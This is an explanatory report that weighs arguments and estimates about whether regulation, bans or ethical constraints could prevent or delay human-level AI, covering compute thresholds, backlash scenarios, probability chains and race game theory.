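# Would regulation and ethical constraints prevent human-level AI from being built?

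## What the claim says and what would make it true

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, about as well as they do. Several companies are trying to build it, and forecasts of when they might succeed run from a few years to several decades. Some people doubt that it will ever arrive because they expect a technical barrier. This report examines the view that social barriers, in the form of regulation and ethical constraints, will prevent it from being built.

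The claim is that human-level AI would threaten so many jobs, rights and lives that societies will not permit it. On this view, laws, public backlash or ethical objections will stop developers before they finish, even if the technology would have worked.

The usual reply is that people often break rules, and that rich companies and states are best placed to break them, bend them or move their work to places where the rules don't apply. On this view, the rewards for building human-level AI are so large that somebody will do it anyway.

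A third group accepts this reply for ordinary regulation but thinks that a ban could work if governments wrote and enforced it specifically to stop human-level AI.

### A different claim: that regulation will make AI safe

Much of the writing on AI risk that mentions regulation is about whether it would keep advanced AI harmless, not whether it would prevent human-level AI from being built. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) catalogues the arguments people give for not worrying about dangerous AI, including one titled "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems". That argument assumes that companies will build advanced AI and that governments will keep it harmless. Yampolskiy replies in one sentence that laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have performed so poorly that it seems unreasonable to rely on law for AI.

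Either of the two claims could be true without the other. A law that requires safety tests might make AI much safer without stopping any project, while a ban that worked would prevent human-level AI from being built, so there would be none to make safe. Weak enforcement would count against both claims, but most other evidence bears on only one of them.

In a longer survey two years later, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) give two versions of the safety argument. The first is that regulation has historically settled the conflicts that arise when a technology has both good and harmful uses, and will do so again. They reply that AI is growing at an unprecedented rate and that regulation is too slow to be the full solution. The second is that governments will step in because they have done so with other technologies. Here they repeat the point about hacking and spam and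 add other ways regulation could fail. Regulators find AI risk hard to assess, so they may write constraints that are too weak or too strong. The rules go out of date quickly. Developers who resent them may make their work harder to observe or move it abroad. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy prefer to rely mainly on professional norms, review boards and cooperation between developers, with law in a supporting role.

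Neither survey lists the prevention claim separately, and the nearest passages mostly count against it. Yampolskiy lists "You can't control research or ban AI" among the objections he leaves for later analysis. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that stopping everything would take "a global police state of some sort" and probably would not work even then. They answer only that, extremes aside, a healthy level of surveillance and checks would reduce risk. AI researchers themselves come closest to expecting prevention. Yampolskiy suggests that they resist talk of danger partly because they fear that a first concession could lead to a moratorium, as with human cloning, or to an outright ban.

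The comparison with spam is a weaker argument against prevention than it looks. Anyone with a laptop can send spam or write a virus, so the police face millions of possible offenders, but training a leading AI model takes equipment that very few organisations have.

### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed meaning. An essay in The Regulatory Review describes a machine with general intelligence as one that has the cognitive capabilities of human beings, "like intelligence, attention, and working memory". This description lists mental faculties, while the definition of human-level AI given above concerns work. The difference matters because a machine can hold far more in memory than any person and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI or human-level AI, and means AI that far exceeds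 people in nearly every cognitive field.

Whether the prevention claim has already failed depends on how human-level AI is defined. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it marked the beginning of the "AGI era". If that means AGI has arrived, regulation and ethical constraints have already failed to prevent it. The claim is still open if AGI must be able to do nearly all cognitive work. Several proposed bans cover only superintelligence, so they could succeed completely while companies sell human-level AI.

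The essay in The Regulatory Review argues that a machine with human intelligence could write software that no human could write, and so would instantly surpass its makers. If so, stopping superintelligence requires stopping human-level AI as well. But a machine that programs only as well as people do writes programs that people could have written, so the conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. A more modest version of the argument is harder to dismiss. A developer could run thousands of copies of such a machine on AI research, day and night, and might then reach superintelligence in months or years.

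### How capable the leading systems are in December 2026

Regulation can prevent human-level AI only if it takes effect before such AI is built, so the present state of the technology matters. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, when it can use tools, and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new measurements on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to a summary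 of MIT Technology Review's reporting (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) finds the same split in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. On this evidence, no public system yet does nearly all cognitive work as well as people, and rules could still come in time.

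How much time is disputed. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples on this scale are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that it handles far shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmarks would predict, and that the gap is widening. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable detail.

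The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from August to October and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, again with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. The company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

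Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If professional evaluators misjudged the pace, a legislature that waits for clear proof may well act too late.

### Training compute, and who can afford it

A developer trains a model of this kind by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a vast body of data and practice tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Lawmakers like this measure because they can write a numerical threshold into a statute. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

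A training run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly 14 million dollars in chip rental, which many companies could pay. This assumes that each AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a fair assumption for a good chip of 2023, and rents for 2 dollars an hour. The run would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 2,900 chips working for 100 days. A run a hundred times larger, at 10^27 operations, would need about 290,000 chips for the same 100 days and cost 1.4 billion dollars in rent. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the larger run would need around 400 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Salaries, data and failed experiments would cost extra.

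Newer chips lower these figures, but still only a handful of companies and states can assemble that much hardware in one place, and a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. This is the main reason to think that rules on frontier AI could work better than rules on spam.

Two things erode the advantage. First, better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that captures every dangerous model today will miss some later. METR's finding at Anthropic supports this point, since a speed-up that does not come from extra compute growth will not show up in a count of operations. Second, models can be copied. Training is expensive, but once a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it open-weight, anyone with suitable machines can run it and the developer permanently loses control over access. The flagship models of November 2026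 are all closed, and customers reach them only through the companies' services.

### Kinds of rule, and restraints that are not rules

People who say that "regulation" will stop AI may have very different laws in mind. A process rule requires reports, tests, audits or safety plans, and a developer who complies may go ahead. Under a licensing system, even a developer who meets every requirement must wait for permission, which the authority can refuse. A moratorium halts a kind of development until a set date or until a condition is met, while a ban has no end date. These categories blur in practice, because a licence with requirements nobody can meet amounts to a ban, as does a moratorium whose condition is never met.

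The essay in The Regulatory Review proposes standards modelled on the review that clinical trials of new drugs go through before they start. Developers would have to assess the implications before they take critical steps, and an agency might verify that they follow the standards. Although this resembles drug law, it is a process rule unless the agency can also refuse permission. The reasoning about timing is sound. A regulator can recall a faulty toaster after the sale, but the essay warns that a recall "may be beside the point" once a machine has outstripped human intelligence.

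Ethical constraints include professional codes, voluntary commitments (public promises by a company that no law enforces) and public disapproval. Engineers may refuse to work on a project, and customers may leave a company over its conduct. But none of this gives anyone the legal power to shut a project down, and the company can usually hire another engineer. Public disapproval has the most force when voters turn it into law, and its effect then depends on what kind of law they get.

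### Five conditions for prevention

Preventing human-level AI means that nobody ever builds it, anywhere, while delaying it means that it is built later than it otherwise would have been. Stopping one developer may do neither. If a regulator shuts down the leading company and its closest rival is six months behind, the delay is six months at most, and less if the leader's staff go to work for the rival. A law that makes one company cancel a model is therefore weak evidence that regulation would prevent human-level AI.

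For rules to prevent human-level AI, all of the following must hold:

1. Governments enact them before anyone has built the system.
2. They cover the systems that matter. A ban confined to superintelligence fails here, and so does a compute threshold that an efficient new method slips under.
3. Developers obey them, or authorities can find and stop those who do not.
4. They bind every capable developer in every country, including armies and other state bodies.
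5. They last. This gets harder with time, because cheaper hardware and better methods keep adding to the number of developers who could do it.

All five conditions may be unlikely to hold together even when each looks likely. If each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. Multiplying five separate estimates will probably give too low a figure, because each condition tends to be more likely when the others hold. For example, a disaster that frightened every major government would make enactment, enforcement and a treaty all more likely.

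Delaying human-level AI would take much less than preventing it. Rules that held back the few richest developers for ten years could postpone it considerably, even if they completely failed the fourth and fifth conditions. To prevent it without the backing of law, ethical objections would have to meet nearly the same conditions as law. They would have to restrain every group able to build the system, including those whose governments want it built, and every group that later becomes able to.

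## The case that regulation will stop or long delay human-level AI

In the best-developed argument that regulation will stop or long delay human-level AI, a weaker AI system does something frightening, and the resulting rules make progress so slow and expensive that human-level AI arrives decades late or not at all. The argument doesn't require a legislature to ban human-level AI.

### An accident, a backlash and decades of delay

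Trevor Klee, who was working on pharmaceuticals, made this case in a 2022 essay contest. The sponsor, a charity called the FTX Future Fund, put the chance of AGI at 20% by January 2043 and 60% by 2100. It offered $1.5 million for an argument that moved the 2043 figure below 3%. Klee objects that the fund justified these estimates only on technical grounds, such as progress in hardware and algorithms. He thinks the nuclear industry made the same mistake in the 1970s, until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned the public against it.

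Klee's argument starts with the weaker systems that will come before AGI, a term he doesn't define. He expects these systems to take over jobs that only people used to do and, as they get better at strategy, to start making management decisions. Eventually one will go wrong in public, or someone will use one to do harm. People will protest, politicians with no earlier interest in AI will take up the issue, and regulators will add requirements until a new model is as hard to develop as a new drug. If the accident is bad enough, for instance if children die, developing one will be as hard as building a new nuclear plant. Klee expects all this to delay AGI by at least a few decades.

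He imagines four such mishaps. In the first, a populist politician uses an AI that buys web domains, fills them with propaganda and invents social media users to promote them. Congress then requires suppliers of large datasets to check who their customers are and what they do with the data. Only universities and big corporations can cope with the new rules, and their internal controls are too burdensome for them to produce AGI soon. In the second, a school's automated security system keeps a lockdown in place during a shooting, trapping pupils inside. Parents demand a human override at the most basic level of all AI, which makes it impossible for any system to form and carry out plans independently. In the third, an AI commentator persuades its viewers that paedophiles staff a school, a deadly riot follows, and developers become legally liable for their models' output. In the fourth, a drug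 cartel uses AI to invent new kinds of methamphetamine, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration claims authority over all AI, so that even routine work takes months of paperwork.

Klee admits that none of these would end AI development. He relies on their combined effect, but his two comparisons, with drugs and with reactors, have different implications. A drug company needs permission to test a substance on people and to sell it, but can make it in its own laboratory first, whereas a power company needs permission before it starts to build a reactor. Under rules like those for drugs, a developer could still build human-level AI, keep it in-house and use it for research, and only something like a reactor licence would stop it from being built.

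Even strict rules may not delay AI for as long as Klee expects. In a passage about AI entering workplaces, *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls regulation "a very strong argument" for a longer lag and attributes almost all the chance of a lag over ten years to it. But the essay notes that regulation delayed even Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, by only about five years. Some jobs will need no government approval, and success in those could help AI win approval for the rest.

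Klee thinks military use of AI could also lead to a crackdown. Since the 1970s, the American navy's Aegis system has been able to detect threats and fire on them by itself, so officers keep a "human in the loop" to approve what it does. Klee sees steady pressure to remove that person, because a ship under attack may have fifteen seconds to respond, and a system that has learned from many soldiers may seem a better judge of targets than the one soldier checking it. He expects a high-profile mishap, or perhaps a terrorist attack with an autonomous drone. Governments might then treat AI as a military technology. Civilians would find it as hard to improve as artillery, and progress would slow to the pace of a fighter-jet programme.

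This second route supports the case for prevention less than the first, because governments do succeed in building complex military technology such as fighter jets. Putting AI under military control would stop start-ups and universities from developing it, but the work would go to organisations with very large budgets and a strong reason to succeed.

Klee is most certain of the first step. He says he doesn't know which of his scenarios will happen, but he knows that some AI accident will cause a scare like the one after Three Mile Island. The serious incidents of 2026 are the first real test of the later steps.

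### Whether China would follow

Klee disagrees with the common reply that a halt in the West would simply let China pull ahead, because he thinks Western fear could spread there in two ways. The less likely one is popular protest, which has occasionally stopped unwanted projects in China, including nuclear plants. The more likely one is that Chinese officials would hear their Western counterparts worry that AGI could become independent of the government or a rival to it, and would act to protect their own control. Klee points out that the Chinese government has often given up economic growth for social stability, as in its crackdown on the big technology companies and its harsh COVID lockdowns.

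This is a better argument than the usual assumption that an authoritarian state will race ahead whatever happens. On this view, Chinese officials have a selfish reason to hold back, so the argument does not depend on trust between the two countries. But an official who fears AI outside the party's control could either stop the work or bring it under the party and continue. The crackdown on technology companies shows that the government will discipline private firms even at great cost, but not that it would give up a technology it could own. Klee's argument is strongest if officials come to believe that nobody, including the party, can control AGI.

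### Why stopping an invention may be easier than stopping its spread

Klee's delay has to hold worldwide for decades, and many writers think that only a tyranny could enforce it. Ben Goertzel's remark about a global police state is one example. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, critics of proposals to pause AI, have raised the same fear. They worry that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better algorithms would eventually let someone build AGI on a personal computer.

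Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied abandoned technologies for the AI Impacts wiki, thinks a "regulatory ratchet" could be enough to prevent AGI. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he describes regulators who keep adding requirements and seldom remove any, until the work is no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy carries on. The title compares two worlds without AGI, one that muddles along and one that turns into a dystopia. Heninger claims only that a world without AGI is plausible, not that it is likely, and he stresses that bans on frightening technologies don't happen without a concerted effort.

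His central claim is that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can prevent its spread. Most of the new work in any industry comes from one or a few cities, and such clusters are hard to create because they need educated people, capital, the rule of law, the prospect of profit and a culture that encourages new ideas. If regulation destroys a cluster, the cluster usually doesn't reappear in another country, and countries that flout international rules tend not to attract innovators. Copying an existing technology is much easier because other countries know that it works and what it is good for, and they can draw on existing designs and skills.

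This reasoning favours the regulator because nobody has built human-level AI yet, but how much it does so depends on what is still missing. If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had, regulating the few places likely to produce the idea might work for a long time. If it needs only more computing power and refinements to methods that companies in several countries already use, most of the invention has already happened and the rest looks more like copying.

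Heninger considers three reasons why AI might be harder to stop than other technologies. Researchers can work on it remotely, anyone can send a finished system across the world as software, and simple economic models imply huge gains for whoever adopts it. On the first, he says that governments can apply the law where the research happens or where the researchers live, and that the United States in particular claims very broad jurisdiction. On the second, he notes that most proposed rules target the hardware needed to train powerful models. On the third, he argues that policymakers don't know whether the gains are real, only that someone is promising them, and that the promise looks to them much like the hype around other technologies. This last argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because legislators can try the leading models themselves.

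Heninger also thinks AI is easier to regulate in some ways. At several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work, so few parties have to cooperate. The size of training runs also helps regulators. Better algorithms reduce that advantage, but Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talent would leave for other industries. If he is right, a long pause would help keep regulation enforceable. A pause on only the largest training runs would help less, since researchers could keep improving algorithms on smaller ones.

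Most of Heninger's historical cases are pauses of about 50 years. He considers them useful evidence about a pause of 100 years and much weaker evidence about one of 1,000. Barnett also grants that a ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years, but he thinks a 1,000-year delay would require something more drastic. Heninger doubts that a police state would do better for that long, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and a police state would not last once even its own elite had stopped believing in it.

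### A ten-step estimate of 0.4%

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave an even lower figure than Klee's in a 2023 entry to a later contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%, roughly meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below a human cost of $25 an hour. This standard is much higher than human-level AI because it includes physical work and a price limit, so a superhuman system that cost too much to run would not meet it.

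They list ten things that must happen and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. The right-hand column below shows the product of the estimates up to each step.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
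| Running costs fall below 25 dollars an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry invents cheap, good robots and builds them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail the work | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
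| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Regulation contributes little to this conclusion. If it were certain not to interfere, the combined probability would rise from 0.40% to only about 0.57% (0.40% / 0.7). The price limit alone cuts the probability more than sixfold. Removing the two steps that human-level AI does not strictly need, the price limit and the robots, would raise the result to about 4.2%. This figure is rough because the other estimates might change too, but it shows that the definition affects the result far more than regulation does.

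Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that disruptive regulation becomes more likely as the world gets closer to transformative AGI. Even so, they estimate a 70% chance that regulation won't delay it past 2043 if everything else is on course. Their very low overall estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 therefore doesn't support the view that law will probably stop AI.

### Objections to the ten steps

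Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people want), objected that the ten steps are not separate events whose probabilities can be multiplied. A war or a shortage of chips makes AGI harder to build but not impossible, and success in one area can make up for failure in another. He compared the method to a mistake about an outcome that depends on the total of five independent quantities, each as likely to be above average as below. The total has an even chance of being above average, but someone who insists that all five must be above average will put the chance at 1/2^5, or about 3%.

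Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, so their numbers already accounted for dependence between the steps. Christiano answered that this doesn't help, and his logic is right. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all five quantities are above average, but the total can be above average even if some of them are not. Sanders had a better reply about the technical steps, which was that the cost estimate averages over a wide range of possible computing needs and so already allows for algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

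He also explained what the last five percentages mean. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays AGI beyond 2043, and Sanders expects that most wars would not. The regulation step makes sense if read the same way, but the right number depends on when the technology would otherwise be ready. A ten-year regulatory delay would push a 2040 arrival past the deadline, but not a 2030 arrival. Sanders points out that such disruptions are much less likely to derail AGI if it turns out to be easy and comes early. Anyone who expects human-level AI soon should therefore give regulation less than a 30% chance of delaying it past 2043, unless they expect a very long delay.

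The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had counted regulation twice. He argued that heavy regulation would slow work on algorithms and hardware, so a world that has completed the first five steps probably doesn't have it, and the later discount for regulation should be much smaller. Sanders answered that the later estimates are conditional on a world where the first five steps would happen if nothing derailed it, not one where they have already happened. This avoids double counting, provided that the first five estimates leave regulation out. Ngo then said that he didn't necessarily disagree with the 70%.

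He still had a broader complaint, that the list contains five ways for progress to be derailed and none for it to recover. An international race, a surge of investment or an expensive AGI that supplied key scientific breakthroughs could each rescue a project that was behind schedule. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders called this approach "very reasonable". Regulators could stop a rescued project too, and applying the same 70% chance of avoiding that would bring the total down to about 10%. Regulation would then lower the estimate by four percentage points, compared with less than a fifth of a point originally, because the technology would be more likely to succeed without it.

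### How sure of a backlash Klee has to be

Klee cuts the Future Fund's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2%. If the fund's estimate leaves out regulation, Klee's cut implies a 90% chance that a backlash delays AGI past 2043, since 20% × (1 − 0.9) = 2%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put that chance at 30%, which would lower the fund's estimate only to 14%.

A probability of 90% is high for an outcome that depends on several conditions. An accident must happen in time, it must turn the public against AI, the resulting rules must be heavy enough to stop frontier work, and China and other countries must follow. If these four conditions are equally likely, each given the ones before it, each needs a probability of about 97%. The first may well be that likely, since there are many ways for an AI system to cause a scandal. That figure is much harder to accept for the third and fourth,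 because Klee's own examples include several rules that would only slow developers down, and his case about China rests on how officials there might react.

Klee doesn't put much weight on the 2%. He offers it "for the sake of this contest" and says he doesn't understand how anyone can put an exact probability on AGI by 2043. He points out that climate scientists argue at length about which assumptions and models to use before they publish a forecast, and that the Future Fund hadn't explained its own. His argument is more convincing without the number, as a reason to think that forecasts of human-level AI based on technology alone are too early.

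Even if both estimates are right, they only cover the period up to 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, after accounting for regulation and all the other obstacles. Klee writes at one point of a delay "for the indefinite future", but his main forecast is a delay of a few decades. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2040, a 30-year delay would push it to 2070.

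## The case that regulation will not stop it

Most people who think regulation will fail to stop human-level AI still expect governments to write plenty of rules. They doubt that any government will ban the work itself, or that its rivals would stop too if it did. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, set out an early version of this view in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012).

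### Before and after an "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel and Pitt think a ban on building human-level AGI is very unlikely, both before and after an "AGI Sputnik", their term for an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI could arrive fairly soon. The term refers to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into the space race.

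They argue that before the moment, governments have too much to lose by restricting AI. Banks already trade with it, the American military plans its logistics with it, and no government would make people give up Google for the cruder search engines of 1997. A government also couldn't easily separate AGI research from work on narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task. A dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop to devise tests for AGI and reached no definite conclusions. And if one country slowed down, others would probably speed up to take the business.

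After that moment, the value of AGI would be so plain that although some countries might ban it, others would go ahead eagerly. Countries negotiate slowly even about obvious threats such as nuclear weapons and pollution, and those still developing AGI would pull further ahead during the talks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

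Goertzel and Pitt allow one exception. If the breakthrough turned out to be partly an illusion and progress then hit severe technical bottlenecks, countries might have time to agree on treaties like those for nuclear weapons. Even then they expect cheating, because AGI research, unlike a nuclear test, leaves no physical traces that other countries can detect from afar.

The AGI Sputnik moment has probably come, since legislators and investors openly discuss human-level AI within a few years. No major government banned AGI research before then, so the first half of the forecast was right. But two of the supporting arguments, that AGI is hard to define and that the research is easy to hide, are weaker now. As long as frontier models need enormous training runs, lawmakers can set a compute threshold instead of defining AGI, and the work is hard to hide.

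Goertzel and Pitt also warn that a failed ban might be worse than no ban, because the work would shift to "rogue nations" that care less about ethics. They grant that even a failed ban would slow AGI somewhat.

### Four arguments that people run together

"They'll do it anyway" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

One argument is that people break rules. Thomas Knapp, a libertarian columnist, argues in The Garrison Center's *Regulatory Capture Won’t Stop the Singularity* (2023) that some regimes would openly ignore a global framework for AI and others would secretly evade it. He expects the best evaders to enjoy the benefits first. Goertzel and Pitt give the smaller examples of a hedge-fund programmer who slips better machine-learning code into a trading system and hackers who put characters more intelligent than the law allows into video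 games. These examples are plausible, but like the comparison with spam, they involve people who couldn't train a frontier model.

Another argument is that rich developers can pay the penalties, lobby against the rules or move. Goertzel and Pitt ask whether regulation would just send AGI research underground or to a few countries with more permissive laws. Knapp expects the industry to capture its regulators, because the experts who staff an agency tend to come from the companies it oversees and later return to them. He thinks the rules would mainly protect firms like OpenAI from competition. If so, there would also be fewer developers to police under a later ban, which Knapp doesn't consider.

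Amodei describes the same problem from inside the industry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even limits on chip exports and modest regulation, because AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year". He puts the value of all labour at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied labour at 20% of the human cost and held a quarter of the market would earn $3 trillion a year (60 × 0.2 × 0.25). A $1 billion fine would equal about three hours of its revenue. However, no developer earns close to this yet, and courts can impose penalties other than fines, such as closing a data centre or sending an executive to prison.

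States may also exempt their own military and intelligence work. Goertzel and Pitt say the American military won't give up its AI planning systems. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) cites a 2021 estimate that China was investing at least $1.6 billion a year in military AI, and a Pentagon request for $1.8 billion in its 2024 budget.

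Those sums show military interest, but they don't show that armies could build human-level AI by themselves. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the American government's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that the difficulty he saw in government was getting the military to use current AI at all. He thought connecting the military's equipment to a common system could take 15 to 20 years. A state that exempted its own work would probably need commercial developers to do most of it, so the exemption would matter most if it also covered contractors.

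The last argument is that the gain from being first is too large to forgo. In May 2023 Bill Gates opposed a six-month pause that more than 1,000 technologists had called for in a letter. Bove reports that Gates thought pausing only the "good guys" would probably hurt them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had recently left Google, refused to sign the letter. He said that people in China wouldn't stop if people in America did, and that it would be very hard to check whether people had stopped.

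Amodei went further in 2026 and called stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he wrote, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would keep going. In a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*, a start-up called Mechanize that wants to automate the whole economy made the stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, and says half-jokingly that humanity lost control of technology 200 or perhaps 50,000 years ago.

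Gates and Hinton give a good reason not to pause alone, but they don't show that a pause binding everyone is impossible. Amodei does argue that it is impossible, but he also wants to slow authoritarian states for a few years by denying them chips, and he says in a footnote that export controls "appear to mostly just work". If that is right, outsiders can hold back even a rich and determined state for a while. He doubts this could last more than a few years, because such states would learn to make their own chips. His evidence therefore counts against prevention much more than against delay.

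Many of these people have been building the technology they say nobody can stop. They know the field well, but they have an obvious interest in the conclusion.

### The race as a game

Simple game theory shows when the race argument works. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace, questions the argument using a game in which two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build AI. A side that builds loses 1 point. If only one side builds, it also takes 10 points from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. The first version of the game, however, fully supports the race argument. Each cell below shows A's result, then B's.

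| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. So A should build regardless of what B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore build and lose 1, although both would have preferred to hold back together and get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that Gates and Hinton had in mind.

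Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each side 10, and that nobody gains anything from building in that case. The averages are then:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither gains by starting to race, so restraint is stable. A race is also stable, because stopping alone would lower a side's payoff from −6 to −10.

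If the chance of disaster is p, building alone is worth 9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p, which is negative once p exceeds 45%. If the rival is building, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so building is better until p reaches 90%. Each side therefore builds regardless of what the other does when p is below 45%, builds only if the other does when p is between 45% and 90%, and never builds when p is above 90%.

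These thresholds depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the disaster is human extinction, counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the first threshold drops from 45% to about 8%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%, so with those payoffs the choice would be close. However, in the game, the builder gains only by taking things from a rival. If building AI also creates new wealth worth 5 to the builder, and the disaster is still a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 56%.

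Holding back in the copying range also takes trust. At a 50% chance of disaster, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will. If the chance of disaster is 80%, A needs to be only 12.5% sure, because building is so much less attractive. Each side also acts on its own estimate of the danger. If A thinks the risk is 10% and B thinks it is 60%, A will build whatever B does, and B will reluctantly follow. The more optimistic side can therefore lead both to build, which makes it much harder for fear alone to end the race.

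The chance of being detected can remove the incentive to cheat even when there is no risk of disaster. Suppose A and B have agreed to hold back, but B can start building in time to catch up if it notices A doing so. A secret project is then worth 9 to A if B misses it and −1 if B spots it, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 90%. If other countries also impose sanctions that take another 5 from a detected cheat, that threshold falls to 60%. With no sanctions but a 30% chance of disaster, it falls to about 43%, although a 30% risk alone would not be enough to deter cheating.

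This is why proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) depend so much on monitoring. B must also notice cheating early, because B can't punish it afterwards if the first side to finish wins for good.

### What a disobeyed rule still does

A rule can be useful even if some people break it. Governments collect most of the taxes they are owed, for example, even though some people evade them. Grace thinks people debating AI often overlook this, and treat a rule as worthless if it won't obstruct every dangerous project. She thinks they also treat any economic incentive to build AI as infinitely strong.

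Evasion is harder still for a project that costs billions. Such a project needs skilled staff, who mostly have careers and families and don't want to be fugitives. It also needs advanced chips from very few suppliers, a lot of electricity, and investors who expect to get their money back. A government can prosecute the staff, block the chips, cut off the power and freeze the money. Even some of these measures would make the project slower and more expensive. An illegal developer also can't sell its models openly, so it loses revenue that would have paid for the next ones.

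All this is much less true of a project that a state protects. Other countries' laws might still keep chips and foreign staff from reaching it, but its own government would supply money and electricity, and nobody would arrest its engineers.

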